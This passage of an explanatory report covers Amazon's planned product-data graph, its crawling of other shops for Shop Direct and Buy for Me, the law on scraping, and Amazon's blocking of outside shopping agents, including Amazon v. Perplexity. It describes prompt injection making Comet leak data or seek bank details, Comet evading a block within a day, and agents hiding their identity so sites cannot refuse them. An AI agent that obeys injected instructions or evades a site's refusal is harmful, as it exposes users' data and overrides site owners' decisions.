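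One number can also cover several versions of a product. GS1's rules call for a new number after some recipe changes, but at the same workshop the food company Mars and its partner K10X presented a pilot on recipe changes, seasonal artwork and promotional packs that share a number. Mars hosts the data itself, and a code on the pack leads an AI agent to the facts for that version. This works well for somebody holding the pack but helps less with an online order, because the shopper can't scan the pack before a warehouse worker has picked it.

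### What a brand would gain

A wrong answer about aspirin could hurt a customer and damage the maker's reputation, even if Amazon's software wrote it. Bayer's *Consumer Health* page describes the company's aim as getting clear guidance to people wherever they look for it, including on e-commerce platforms. If Bayer sends the label text directly, an assistant needs to rely less on reviews or an old listing. It could still confuse the 81 mg and 325 mg tablets, but it would at least have the correct doses.

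P&G has a more commercial reason. Its sales rose only about 1.5%, to $22.21 billion, in the second quarter of its 2026 fiscal year. Digital Commerce 360 reported that much of the earnings call was about competing as growth moves to Amazon and other online shops. Andre Schulten, the finance chief, listed product content and claims on retail sites among the things P&G had to improve. P&G's 2026 annual report described working with retailers beyond "their traditional role as merchants" and mentioned shopping agents and AI search. None of this is specifically about the World Product Graph, but a data trial with Amazon would fit P&G's stated strategy well.

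Brands also have to consider what their competitors will do. For example, two detergent makers of equal size might each have to spend $1 million a year to supply full data. If only one supplies it, the assistant recommends that brand more often, and $3 million of yearly profit moves to it from the other. If both supply it, neither gains on the other. Each maker is $2 million a year better off supplying the data whatever its competitor does, because it spends $1 million to either gain $3 million or avoid losing $3 million. Both therefore supply it, and each ends up $1 million a year poorer than if neither had.

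The example leaves out sales that better answers might add for everyone, and it assumes that the assistant favors products with fuller records. That assumption is plausible because empty fields can keep a product out of the assistant's search. IQVIA goes further in *An Agentic AI-Powered Consumer Health Revolution*, where it expects agents to become "powerful gatekeepers" that favor brands with structured data and good clinical evidence. In *When the AI agent goes shopping, data quality makes all the difference*, Van Rompaey (2026) says GS1 holds a similar view. IQVIA advises health companies and GS1 runs the data standards, so both benefit if brands believe this.

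### What a brand would risk

A brand could lose visits to its own website, but this would matter little to Coca-Cola. Few people buy soft drinks or detergent directly from the manufacturer, which earns money whichever shop they use.

A printer maker has much more to lose. Suppose it sells 10,000 ink cartridges a year on its own site at a profit of $12 each, and would make $7 on a cartridge sold through Amazon. After it gives Amazon its list of compatible ink, customers who would have bought 5,000 of those cartridges on its site find out on Amazon which ink fits and buy there instead. If they buy 4,000 cartridges from the brand and 1,000 from other companies, the maker loses $20,000 on the sales that moved to Amazon and $12,000 on the sales that went to competitors. It would need about 4,600 extra sales on Amazon to make up the $32,000.

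The plan in the document relies heavily on product relationships, and the companies with the best data on which products work together often sell the accessories themselves. P&G has some data of this kind, since its Oral-B brush heads and Gillette blades fit only certain handles, but Coca-Cola's drinks don't have to be compatible with other products. The reported partnerships are therefore weak evidence that makers of printers or power tools would join.

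Brands' dependence on Amazon would develop more slowly. If shoppers came to trust Amazon's answers, a brand would find it hard to withdraw, and Amazon could charge it more for sponsored placement in those answers. Suppliers can leave Amazon's current data program by no longer publishing to it, but Amazon would presumably keep the old data, which would become less accurate over time.

GS1's *The core relevance of trusted identification and data in an AI-driven world* (2025) warns that AI models will face conflicting and incomplete information if every company builds a closed system for product data. Mars's approach avoids some of this problem because any agent can read data that the brand hosts. A brand could host its own data and still send Amazon a feed if its contract allowed both.

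### Amazon's record with sellers' data

Brands also compete with Amazon, which sells own-brand goods, including painkillers in the US. In 2021 Reuters reported on thousands of pages of internal documents about Amazon's private brands in India. According to Verdict's summary, the documents indicated that staff had copied popular products from merchants on the site and rigged search results so that Amazon's versions appeared higher.

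In one case, staff decided to "follow measurements of" John Miller, a shirt brand that was selling well. A 2016 document set out a plan to work with the manufacturers that merchants used, so that the copies would match the originals in quality. Staff also used data on other brands to plan Solimo, a private brand of health and household goods that Amazon later sold in the US and Britain.

Amazon told Reuters it could not verify documents it hadn't seen and believed the claims were "factually incorrect and unsubstantiated". It also denied favoring its own brands in search. Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, had told Congress in 2020 that company policy barred staff from using individual sellers' data to help Amazon's private brands, but he could not guarantee that no one had ever broken it.

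In December 2022 the European Commission closed an antitrust case after Amazon promised not to use independent sellers' non-public data to compete with them. The promise covers Amazon's employees and its automated systems, and the Commission made it legally binding without ruling that Amazon had broken the law. The promise has a five-year term, which ends in December 2027, about two months after the launch date in the leaked draft. The EU's Digital Markets Act has imposed a similar ban on Amazon since March 2024, with no end date.

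These rules may not help Coca-Cola or P&G much. They protect businesses that sell through Amazon's marketplace, while big consumer brands often sell to Amazon wholesale. They also cover only non-public data, and most of the facts in a feed, such as the dose of an aspirin tablet, are on the label, where competitors can read them.

For that reason, a feed of label facts adds little to the risk of copying. Measurements and other design details would help an imitator more, as the shirts show. But in the Indian case, Amazon first had to know which shirts were worth copying, and it already has sales figures for everything on its site. With the World Product Graph, it would also learn what shoppers ask about products it doesn't sell. If thousands of people asked for a chewable version of a painkiller, Amazon would know before the maker did. A large brand could reasonably demand a copy of those questions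 in return for its data.

### Who else has the same reasons?

Big consumer brands are the easiest to recruit because their records are already in a standard form. Amazon's 2025 guide invited all its suppliers of consumables to connect, and Coca-Cola, Bayer and P&G all sell consumables. Amazon can also charge some suppliers fees for missing shipping data, and GS1 UK promotes the network partly as a way to avoid them. Large brands also have bargaining power, whereas a small firm would have to accept Amazon's standard terms. P&G apparently got a meeting of chief executives.

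The proposal was written to win support, so it may name these companies because their fame would impress Amazon's managers, rather than because they were the keenest to join.

A small maker, like a small shop, could gain more from visibility. But it may have nobody whose job is to maintain product records, and Syndigo charges for publishing to Amazon by the number of products and countries. Many small firms will probably keep typing facts into Amazon's forms. The World Product Graph would most need the products of small firms that don't sell on Amazon, but those firms have no such forms to fill in.

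Rival retailers have the weakest reasons to take part. If they refuse, Amazon could still get many of the same facts from the brands, but not facts about the retailers' store-brand products. Walmart, for example, sells painkillers under its own brand, Equate, and decides who gets the data on them. If a shopper on Amazon asks whether Equate tablets are the same as Bayer's, Amazon would have to get the answer from Walmart's website, because no other brand's feed would contain it.

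## May Amazon collect product data from other retailers' websites?

In the US, Amazon can probably collect facts from other shops' public pages, such as the price and dose of Walmart's painkillers. It has less freedom to copy photographs, password-protected pages or, in Europe, large parts of a catalogue. Reuters could not determine how Amazon would crawl other shops for the World Product Graph, but Amazon already copies product data from many of them for two existing services.

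### Shop Direct and Buy for Me

Shop Direct shows other merchants' products in Amazon's search results and sends shoppers to those merchants' sites. Amazon introduced it in February 2025, according to Retail Brew's *amazon expands shop direct with three new partners* (2026).

Buy for Me lets shoppers buy from another shop without leaving Amazon. Mathew (2025) reported in *Amazon launches 'Buy for Me' feature* that Amazon began testing it with a small group of US customers in April 2025. According to Amazon, the shopper confirms the address, shipping fee and payment method on an Amazon checkout page before Amazon's agent places the order. The other shop sends the confirmation email and handles delivery, returns and complaints.

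Both services have grown quickly, according to Amazon's figures. The two 2025 figures in the table come from The Independent, those for March 2026 from an Amazon announcement, and the latest from Schock's *Amazon Shop Direct* (2026).

| Date | Products in Shop Direct | Products in Buy for Me |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | not given | 65,000 |
| November 2025 | not given | more than 500,000 |
| March 2026 | over 100 million, from more than 400,000 merchants | tens of millions |
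| November 2026 | hundreds of millions | not given |

The November 2026 figure is the least clear. According to Schock, Amazon said customers had discovered hundreds of millions of products from other shops since the launch. That count could include products Amazon has since removed. If all of them are still listed, Shop Direct is now roughly as large as Amazon's own store, which Amazon also describes as carrying hundreds of millions of products.

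Amazon began accepting product feeds for Shop Direct in March 2026. Merchants could send them through Feedonomics, Salsify or CEDCommerce, which already distribute product data to other sites, and Amazon's copy of their prices and stock would update in real time. Digital Commerce 360 noted that Amazon's assistant would also use the data in its answers. EMARKETER's *Amazon makes it easier for brands to drive sales* reported that Amazon charged no commission on the resulting sales and declined to discuss how it might earn money from them later. EMARKETER also expected a self-service portal for merchants in March, but Schock reported its launch in November, so it seems to have arrived about seven months late.

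A merchant who sends a feed gives Amazon permission to use the data. *Amazon’s Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping* (Thompson, 2026), an apparently AI-generated article, describes the terms as a worldwide, royalty-free license to use and adapt the data. But Amazon already listed more than 400,000 merchants when it announced the feeds, so it had probably collected most of their data in another way. Amazon takes descriptions, images, prices and ratings from merchants' sites and refreshes them regularly, according to its FAQ page, as quoted in Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026). The crawling in the leaked plan would therefore extend something Amazon already does.

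### Shops that never signed up

Angie Chua founded the stationery brand Bobo Design Studio in 2016 and had always avoided selling on Amazon. In late December 2025 she noticed unusual orders from a "buyforme.amazon" email address, many of them for products that were out of stock or that she no longer sold. She told the local broadcaster KESQ that Amazon had listed her entire catalogue without her consent (*Palm Springs small business alleges Amazon listed products for sale without consent*). One listing, for a vinyl sticker, showed a picture of pants, which she has never sold.

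Four other merchants made similar complaints to Modern Retail. Amanda Stewart, who runs the children's clothing shop Mochi Kids, found about 4,000 of her products on Amazon. One of her suppliers does not allow its goods on Amazon, and she had to assure the supplier that she hadn't put them there. Emi Moon, a digital artist, found that Amazon had even listed her gift cards.

Sammy Gorin's case is the most serious legally. Gorin sells paper goods to shops at wholesale prices through a password-protected part of her website, where buyers must prove they are exempt from sales tax. She said she was able to buy one of these wholesale products through Buy for Me. If so, Amazon's software reached something she had meant to keep private. The most likely explanation may be innocent. For example, the password may have protected the menu but not the product page, so Amazon's software could have found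 the page without getting past any barrier.

Chua's online survey collected 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed their products without consent. Brands chose whether to respond, so the survey can't show how common such listings are. Merchants who never looked for their brand on Amazon would not have known to answer.

Amazon replied that it was testing the programs, had received positive feedback, and let businesses opt out at any time by email. It removed Chua's products after she asked, but she said incomplete listings with jumbled titles remained. Amazon had said at the launch of Buy for Me that brands could choose whether to take part, but their only choice was to leave after discovering they had been included. Modern Retail (2026) reported in March that Amazon can't track whether Shop Direct referrals end in a purchase, which makes its claim that the programs bring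 merchants extra sales hard to check.

Value Added Resource's *Amazon’s “Buy For Me” Agentic AI Sparks Backlash* quotes a post in which an unnamed shop owner says Amazon listed the shop's products at a markup and that customers' banks reversed 28% of the payments. A markup would contradict Amazon's statement that prices come from merchants' sites, but the merchant could have mistaken an out-of-date price for a markup.

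The errors (old stock data and a picture attached to the wrong product) are typical of crawling. They matter more in Buy for Me than in a search engine because a customer has already paid by the time the merchant notices.

### How Amazon tracks other shops' prices

Amazon has a longer history of collecting prices. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc* (2023), an antitrust complaint separate from the 2026 suit over advertising, alleges that Amazon runs a "sophisticated surveillance network of web crawlers" to find lower prices elsewhere online. The FTC says that when a seller's product is cheaper on another site, Amazon punishes the seller and may remove its offer from the Buy Box, the part of a product page with the "Add to Cart" button, or move the product far down the search results. A Bloomberg report carried by Daily Maverick (2023) describes emails in which Amazon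 tells merchants to "take action" on their prices.

Suppose a seller charges $26 for Cartridge 40XL on Amazon and $24 on its own site, where it pays no Amazon fees. Amazon's crawler finds the lower price, and the seller loses the Buy Box. The seller could cut its Amazon price to $24, but the fees may leave it with too little profit, so it raises the price on its own site to $26. Shoppers on that site then pay $2 more, even if they never use Amazon. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that the FTC and the states suing with it put the total cost to American consumers at more than $11 billion a year.

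The complaint also describes Project Nessie, an algorithm that predicted which products other shops would mark up if Amazon raised its prices first. Insurance Journal (2023) reported the FTC's claim that Nessie brought Amazon more than a billion dollars. Amazon says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool. Its spokesman told Courthouse News that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, that it didn't work as intended, and that Amazon scrapped it years ago. Amazon defends its wider pricing rules as a matter of customer trust.

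Judge John H. Chun is scheduled to try the case without a jury in Seattle starting March 29, 2027. Both sides responded to each other's last major pretrial requests on November 25, 2026, and their replies are due on December 23. The trial date could still move, since Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute over whether delays in a California case should push it back.

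In this part of the complaint, the FTC objects to what Amazon allegedly does with the prices and doesn't argue that reading them is illegal. If the World Product Graph gave Amazon fuller data on other shops' listings, Amazon could find more sellers who charge less elsewhere. That could lead to the same antitrust complaint even if Amazon had collected every price lawfully.

### What US law protects

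US copyright does not cover facts. In the leading case, *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), Feist copied listings from Rural's telephone directory after Rural refused to license them. The Supreme Court ruled for Feist, holding that nobody gains copyright in facts by working hard to collect them. Copyright covers a collection of facts only if someone selected or arranged them with some originality. An alphabetical list of names did not qualify, and a list of ink cartridges sorted by price probably wouldn't either.

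Photographs, however, can be copyrighted. In *Ets-Hokin v. Skyy Spirits* (2000), a federal appeals court held that even plain advertising photographs of a vodka bottle were original enough. A product description can also qualify if its writer had real choices to make, but one like "Black ink cartridge, 500 pages" probably doesn't.

A crawler has to copy a whole page before software can extract the price. In *Ticketmaster v. Tickets.com* (2003), a federal judge in California accepted such temporary copies as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission, because Tickets.com kept only facts such as dates and prices. Fair use may not cover copying that makes use of a rival's wording. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), a federal judge in Delaware rejected the defense after Ross used Thomson Reuters's summaries of court decisions to train a competing legal search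 tool. Ross appealed. Amazon would be safer extracting a fact from a rival's product description, such as a printer cartridge's page yield, than training a model on the description's wording.

A website's terms can forbid copying that copyright law allows. According to ConductAtlas, Amazon's own terms forbid visitors from collecting product descriptions and prices. But terms are a contract, so they bind only visitors who accepted them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), an appeals court found that terms linked at the bottom of a page did not bind a shopper who had never opened them. A company that knows the terms and keeps using the site is more likely to be bound. In *Southwest Airlines v. Kiwi.com* (2021), a Texas judge ordered a travel site to stop taking fares from Southwest's website in breach of its terms, even though copyright does not protect facts such as fares.

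The wording of the terms also matters. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), Meta sued Bright Data, which collects and sells web data, for copying public Facebook and Instagram pages. The judge ruled for Bright Data on the contract claim because Meta's terms governed people's use of their accounts, and Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had copied anything while logged in. A shop could write broader terms. But later that year, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, another judge in the same district dismissed X's claims over the copying of public posts, partly because X was trying to use state law to control material it had no copyright in. Courts disagree about how far a contract can restrict the copying of public data.

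The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking, forbids access to a computer "without authorization". Its best-known crawling case is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. The company hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to quit, and LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017. In a preliminary ruling in 2022, the appeals court for the western states, including Amazon's home state of Washington, held that the CFAA probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can open without a password. But the trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop.

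The legal position is different when a site requires a password. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court ruled that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook members' accounts, with their consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. Amazon relies on the same law against Perplexity, whose agent shops inside customers' Amazon accounts. A company that sues under the CFAA usually also has to prove a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. In January 2025 a federal judge in Delaware overturned a jury verdict for Ryanair against Booking.com because the airline had not proved that much.

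### The database right in Europe

The European Union protects some collections of facts that US law does not. Under a 1996 directive, whoever makes a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database can stop others from taking all or a substantial part of it. The right lasts 15 years and restarts after a substantial new investment. Taking small parts repeatedly and systematically can also infringe it. Only people and companies based in the EU qualify, so a US shop can't use this right against Amazon.

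The EU's highest court has limited the right in two ways. In *British Horseracing Board v. William Hill* (2004), it held that only money spent on collecting or checking existing data counts towards the right, not money spent on creating data. In *CV-Online Latvia v. Melons* (2021), a case about a search engine for job adverts, it held that copying infringes the right only if it threatens the database maker's chance to recover its investment.

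### A price, a photograph and a catalogue

Suppose Shop C publicly lists Cartridge 40XL at $24. In the US, Amazon can almost certainly record this price because it is a fact on a public page. The best claim against Amazon would be that it broke Shop C's terms of use, but Shop C would struggle to show that copying one price caused it any loss. The European database right gives Shop C little help either, since it created the price itself and one price is a tiny part of its data.

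If Shop C took its own picture of the cartridge and Amazon shows it at full size on a Buy for Me page, a fair use defense looks weak, because Amazon is using the picture for the purpose Shop C took it for, to sell the cartridge. Small pictures in search results are easier to defend. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007), in which Google was also a defendant, an appeals court held that Google's thumbnails were probably fair use because they helped people find the originals.

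Shop C may still find a lawsuit pointless. It must register the picture with the US Copyright Office before it can sue. If it registered too late, it can claim only its actual losses and Amazon's profits from the copying, which could be a few dollars for one ink cartridge. If the picture came from the cartridge's maker, Shop C has no claim, and Amazon can ask the maker for permission. Amazon could avoid most of the risk by taking facts from pictures without displaying them.

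Suppose Amazon copies the listings for all 50,000 products on a shop's site and checks them every hour. In the US, the facts are as free to copy as they would be for a single product, but the shop could sue over up to 50,000 pictures and would have a larger claim under its terms. It could also complain about the load on its servers, since hourly checks amount to 1.2 million page visits a day. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a California judge ordered an auction search site that had been visiting eBay about 100,000 times a day to stop crawling it. California's supreme court later made such claims harder to win by requiring actual or threatened harm to the computer system, which a small shop could show more easily than eBay.

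In Europe, whether Amazon may copy a retailer's data may depend on which parts of the catalogue it takes. A German ink retailer, for example, creates its own prices, so what it spends on setting them doesn't count toward the database right. But if it has spent years collecting lists of compatible printers from hundreds of makers and checking them, that work could count as an investment in obtaining and verifying data. If Amazon copied the lists and used them to answer shoppers' questions, the retailer could lose visits and the revenue that pays for this work. Relations between products, such as compatibility, may therefore be among the hardest facts for Amazon to take lawfully from European retailers. Amazon could avoid this problem by using feeds from the printer makers.

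### How a shop can refuse a crawler

A shop can make crawling harder without going to court, but each method has a cost or a gap.

| Method | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Asks named crawlers to stay away | A crawler can ignore it |
| Rate limit | Slows or stops a visitor that opens too many pages | A crawler can spread its visits over many addresses |
| Address block | Refuses visits from a company's known servers | Many unrelated services also run on Amazon's cloud |
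| Browser test | Makes the visitor's browser solve a puzzle before the page loads | Delays customers, and some software passes |
| Login | Shows prices only to people with an account | Hides the prices from Google and from new customers |

Shopify, which provides software for online shops, has added a default policy on robots and agents to its merchants' sites, according to Modern Retail. Shops can also block purchases instead of visits. The merchant whose payments were reversed used a Shopify tool to stop further Buy for Me orders. This ended the losses but would not have removed the listings.

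These methods also differ in their legal effect. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled in the publisher Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI that robots.txt is not a technical lock under the US law against breaking copy protection. A login gives a site much stronger legal protection, because it can make the CFAA apply.

A refusal that software can read has more legal force in the EU. Under a 2019 directive, companies may copy material to analyze it with software if they have lawful access to it and the owner has not reserved its rights. For material on the web, the reservation must be machine-readable. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled that a photo agency's reservation, written in ordinary prose, did not meet this requirement in 2021. A European shop that wants to keep Amazon out therefore has reason to put its refusal in robots.txt as well as in its terms.

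A shop that suspects copying can also use Rural's method and list a cartridge that doesn't exist. If the cartridge then appears on Amazon, the shop has good evidence of where the data came from, although it would have to cancel any orders customers placed with it for the cartridge.

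## Why does Amazon block outside AI agents, and is that consistent with crawling others?

Amazon tries to keep other companies' software out of its store while planning to send its own software into theirs. Amazon says an outside agent should identify itself and leave when a site refuses it. It says Comet and Muse both broke this rule, but Amazon's own Buy for Me button doesn't clearly follow it either.

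### The blocks since 2025

Amazon's early blocks were lines in robots.txt. In August 2025 it added rules against six more AI crawlers, including some from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). It also restricted software from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity that year. Juozas Kaziukėnas, the independent analyst who spotted the August change, thought Amazon wanted to stop AI companies from training models on its data, and that it was too late to do so. Digiday reported that Walmart and eBay had made no such changes at that point.

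Amazon goes beyond robots.txt with shopping agents and tries to detect and block them, as it did with Comet in August 2025. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) told Perplexity that a new version of Comet had got around the block within 24 hours.

Amazon next began blocking Muse on Sunday, September 20, 2026, less than three weeks after Meta launched it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Meta had first declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse.

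Reports that Amazon blocked Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, are from October, though the block is sometimes dated to September. A user posted a screenshot of Amazon's warning on October 15, according to *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 字母榜. Amazon doesn't appear to have announced the block, so the evidence comes from users. The warning closely matches the one that Muse's users saw, which makes the reports credible.

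Musk told users to send Grok Bot to other shops, where it could find cheaper goods. He also promised that SpaceX, which owns xAI, would compensate anyone whose agent bought the wrong thing or leaked their card details. *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, adds that Musk suggested, possibly as a joke, starting a competitor to Amazon.

财联社 also reports, apparently mistakenly, that Amazon has sued over Google's and OpenAI's assistants. The headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) mentions only a plan to block those companies' agents.

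### Amazon v. Perplexity

The dispute began in November 2024, a year before the lawsuit, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed. Kaba wrote that customers risked having trouble returning products bought this way. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies settled on terms. Comet avoided the problem of shared accounts by working inside each customer's own account, but Amazon had not agreed to that.

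Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025, the day after the deadline in Kaba's letter. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a person. Amazon brought the claims under the federal anti-hacking law (the CFAA) and a similar California law.

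The outcome so far has depended on how Comet works. Suppose a customer asks it to find ink for Printer 200 on Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, gives the appeals court's account of what happens:

1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. Comet's agent takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
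3. The servers send back an instruction, such as which link to open.
4. The browser follows the instruction, Amazon sends the next page, and the cycle repeats.

A brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and three other organizations said that Perplexity's servers receive pictures of Amazon's pages but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges found this consistent with how both companies described their systems.

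Perplexity argued in its defence that the customer is the one using Amazon and the agent only helps. It compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does far more than display pages, and that Perplexity had likened its agent to an efficient human shopper.

| Date | Step in the case |
|---|---|
| November 4, 2025 | Amazon sues in federal court in San Francisco |
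| March 9, 2026 | The trial court orders Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of customers' Amazon accounts |
| March 17, 2026 | The order was due to take effect, but the appeals court suspends it |
| June 11, 2026 | Three appeals judges hear the case in Seattle |
| August 4, 2026 | The judges cancel the order and send the case back |
| September 10, 2026 | The appeals court refuses to reconsider |
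| September 21, 2026 | Amazon files an amended complaint |

### What became of the computer-fraud claim

The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorization. The trial court focused on authorization. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that a customer's permission was not enough because Amazon had not given its own.

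The appeals judges decided the case on the word "whoever." Judge Milan Smith wrote for them that it means a person or an organization, and that Comet's agent is a tool. The customer is therefore the one who accesses Amazon's computers, so the judges didn't need to decide whether Perplexity had authorization. The California claim failed for the same reason.

Amazon had relied on the *Power Ventures* ruling about Facebook members' accounts. The judges distinguished that case because Power's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook, while Perplexity's instructions go through the customer's computer. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes a closer precedent, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to a user's computer. Perplexity's Comet is more active than that extension, but neither company's servers contacted the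 website's servers.

The judges also considered what Amazon's reading of the CFAA would mean for customers. The law carries criminal penalties, so customers might be committing crimes if shopping with an unwelcome agent counted as hacking. At the June hearing, one judge had already worried about "unintended consequences", according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

Amazon's claim is much weaker than it was, but Amazon can still pursue it. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, which is the test for an order before trial. They sent the case back to the trial court, although Deutscher (2026) wrote in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* that they dismissed it. Amazon then asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, calling Comet's agent "uniquely reckless" in a filing quoted in Law360's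 *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

In its amended complaint, the latest known step in the case, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved. Constantin says the new complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The accusation could still help the fraud claim, because if Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers contact its own directly, the main fact behind the August ruling would no longer hold.

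The judges left contract law open as a route, writing in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. But customers accepted those terms when they opened their accounts, so it is less obvious how Amazon can enforce them against Perplexity. The law professor Eric Goldman, whose blog published *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), asks there whether Amazon could now sue the users instead. Amazon would have little reason to sue people who are trying to buy something from it.

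Goldman also recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. As Goldman reads it, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets and helped them run it. If that is right, a company can be liable for software its customers operate, and Amazon might still beat Perplexity on other grounds.

### Why robots.txt could not stop Muse

A robots.txt rule names the software it applies to, but Muse gave Amazon no name to use, as Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. Browsers and crawlers normally send a short text called a user agent with each page request, and honest crawlers put their names in it. Deutscher reports that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves in their requests, but Amazon says Muse doesn't.

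A rule addressed to all robots would not have solved this. Software that browses as a person would has no need to open robots.txt.

Agents also have a good reason not to identify themselves, because those that do are the easiest for sites to block. According to Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a user agent that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet.

Amazon relied instead on its Conditions of Use and a technical barrier. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a popup stating that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated terms they had agreed to. This wording fits the August ruling, because it treats the customer as the visitor. The underlying requirement predates any changes Amazon made to its terms in 2026, since Kaba had cited "Agent Terms" in the Conditions of Use in October 2025.

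Amazon may have a better CFAA claim against Meta than against Perplexity, though it doesn't appear to have brought one. Meta runs each copy of Muse in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, which Deutscher describes as isolated from the rest of Meta's infrastructure. If Muse opens Amazon's pages from there rather than from the customer's phone, Meta's computers contact Amazon's directly. Cooley and Ropes & Gray both warn that such a design could lead to a different result in court. Manic's summary, which describes the CFAA as "gone" by the time Amazon blocked Muse, may therefore be too strong.

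### Amazon's stated reasons

Amazon gave Bishop three reasons for blocking Muse: security, privacy and transparency.

Any agent that reads web pages faces a security risk from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a page or an email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Kaba cited reports from 2025 that one click could make Comet steal data, and that Comet would open an obvious phishing email, visit the malicious site and ask its user for bank details. The appeals judges were still unconvinced by Amazon's security concerns, perhaps because a browser flaw threatens users on every site, not just Amazon.

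A second agent, Sentinel, reduces some of these dangers by reviewing purchases and keeping card numbers and passwords away from Muse. But Deutscher reports that Meta can, in theory, read the data in customers' copies of Muse until Meta finishes a more private version. Amazon's worry about passwords is therefore reasonable, even though Meta says Muse itself cannot see them.

Amazon objects on privacy grounds that Muse can open a customer's account pages and purchase history. Muse does this when the customer asks, so it isn't a leak in the usual sense. Amazon also complains that agents show people products without considering their shopping history. The two complaints conflict, because an agent can't use a history it isn't allowed to read.

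Transparency is Amazon's strongest argument, at least against Perplexity, which chose not to identify its agent. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says respect restaurants' and airlines' decisions about whether to take part.

Amazon would probably have refused access even if Comet had identified itself, though. Ropes & Gray reports that before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products would not be authorized to use the store. Amazon later asked both Perplexity and Meta to remove its store from their agents. An agent that operates "openly" lets Amazon identify and refuse it.

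### The commercial reading

*Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon wants to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads. Perplexity has an interest in this argument, but some of the evidence for it comes from Amazon. Amazon states in its court complaint that it doesn't bill advertisers when an agent views their adverts. Kaba's letter lists the disruption of Amazon's "customer relationships" among the harms and includes a one-paragraph complaint that Comet degrades a shopping experience on which Amazon has spent billions of dollars. Most of the letter, though, is about concealment, data security and computer fraud.

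Other companies face the same security risks but have chosen differently. 财联社 reports that "Spotify", almost certainly a slip for Shopify, announced in September that all its online stores welcome AI agents. Shopify earns money when merchants sell more, and unlike Amazon it doesn't depend on shoppers browsing a single store full of adverts. The two companies' policies fit their different incentives better than any difference in risk.

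Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has not rejected outside agents in principle. Customer Experience Dive quoted him as expecting to "find ways to partner" with them, while complaining that their prices and delivery estimates were often wrong. This fits both readings, because a partnership could fix the errors and also let Amazon negotiate over adverts, data and fees.

A good test would be whether Amazon allows an agent that identifies itself, protects passwords, passes an outside security audit and shows correct prices. If Amazon refused, its stated reasons could not explain why. For now, it seems most likely that both motives matter. The security problems are real, but Amazon would have reason to block agents even if someone solved them.

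Blocking outside agents also has a downside for Amazon. 财联社 reports that Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, called the blocking perhaps the only chance for Amazon's competitors to grow quickly, because people want agents to shop for them and don't want to use Amazon's own. Amazon presumably expects to lose more by letting the agents in than by blocking them.

### Where Amazon's distinction holds

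Critics say Amazon is hypocritical because it forbids other companies to do what it plans to do itself. Whether they are right depends on which software one compares.

| Software | Where it works | Does it identify itself? | Does it buy? | What happens when a site refuses it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's named crawlers | Public pages | Yes | No | Amazon says owners can control them through robots.txt |
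| World Product Graph crawler (planned) | Other retailers' sites | Unknown | Not reported | Unknown |
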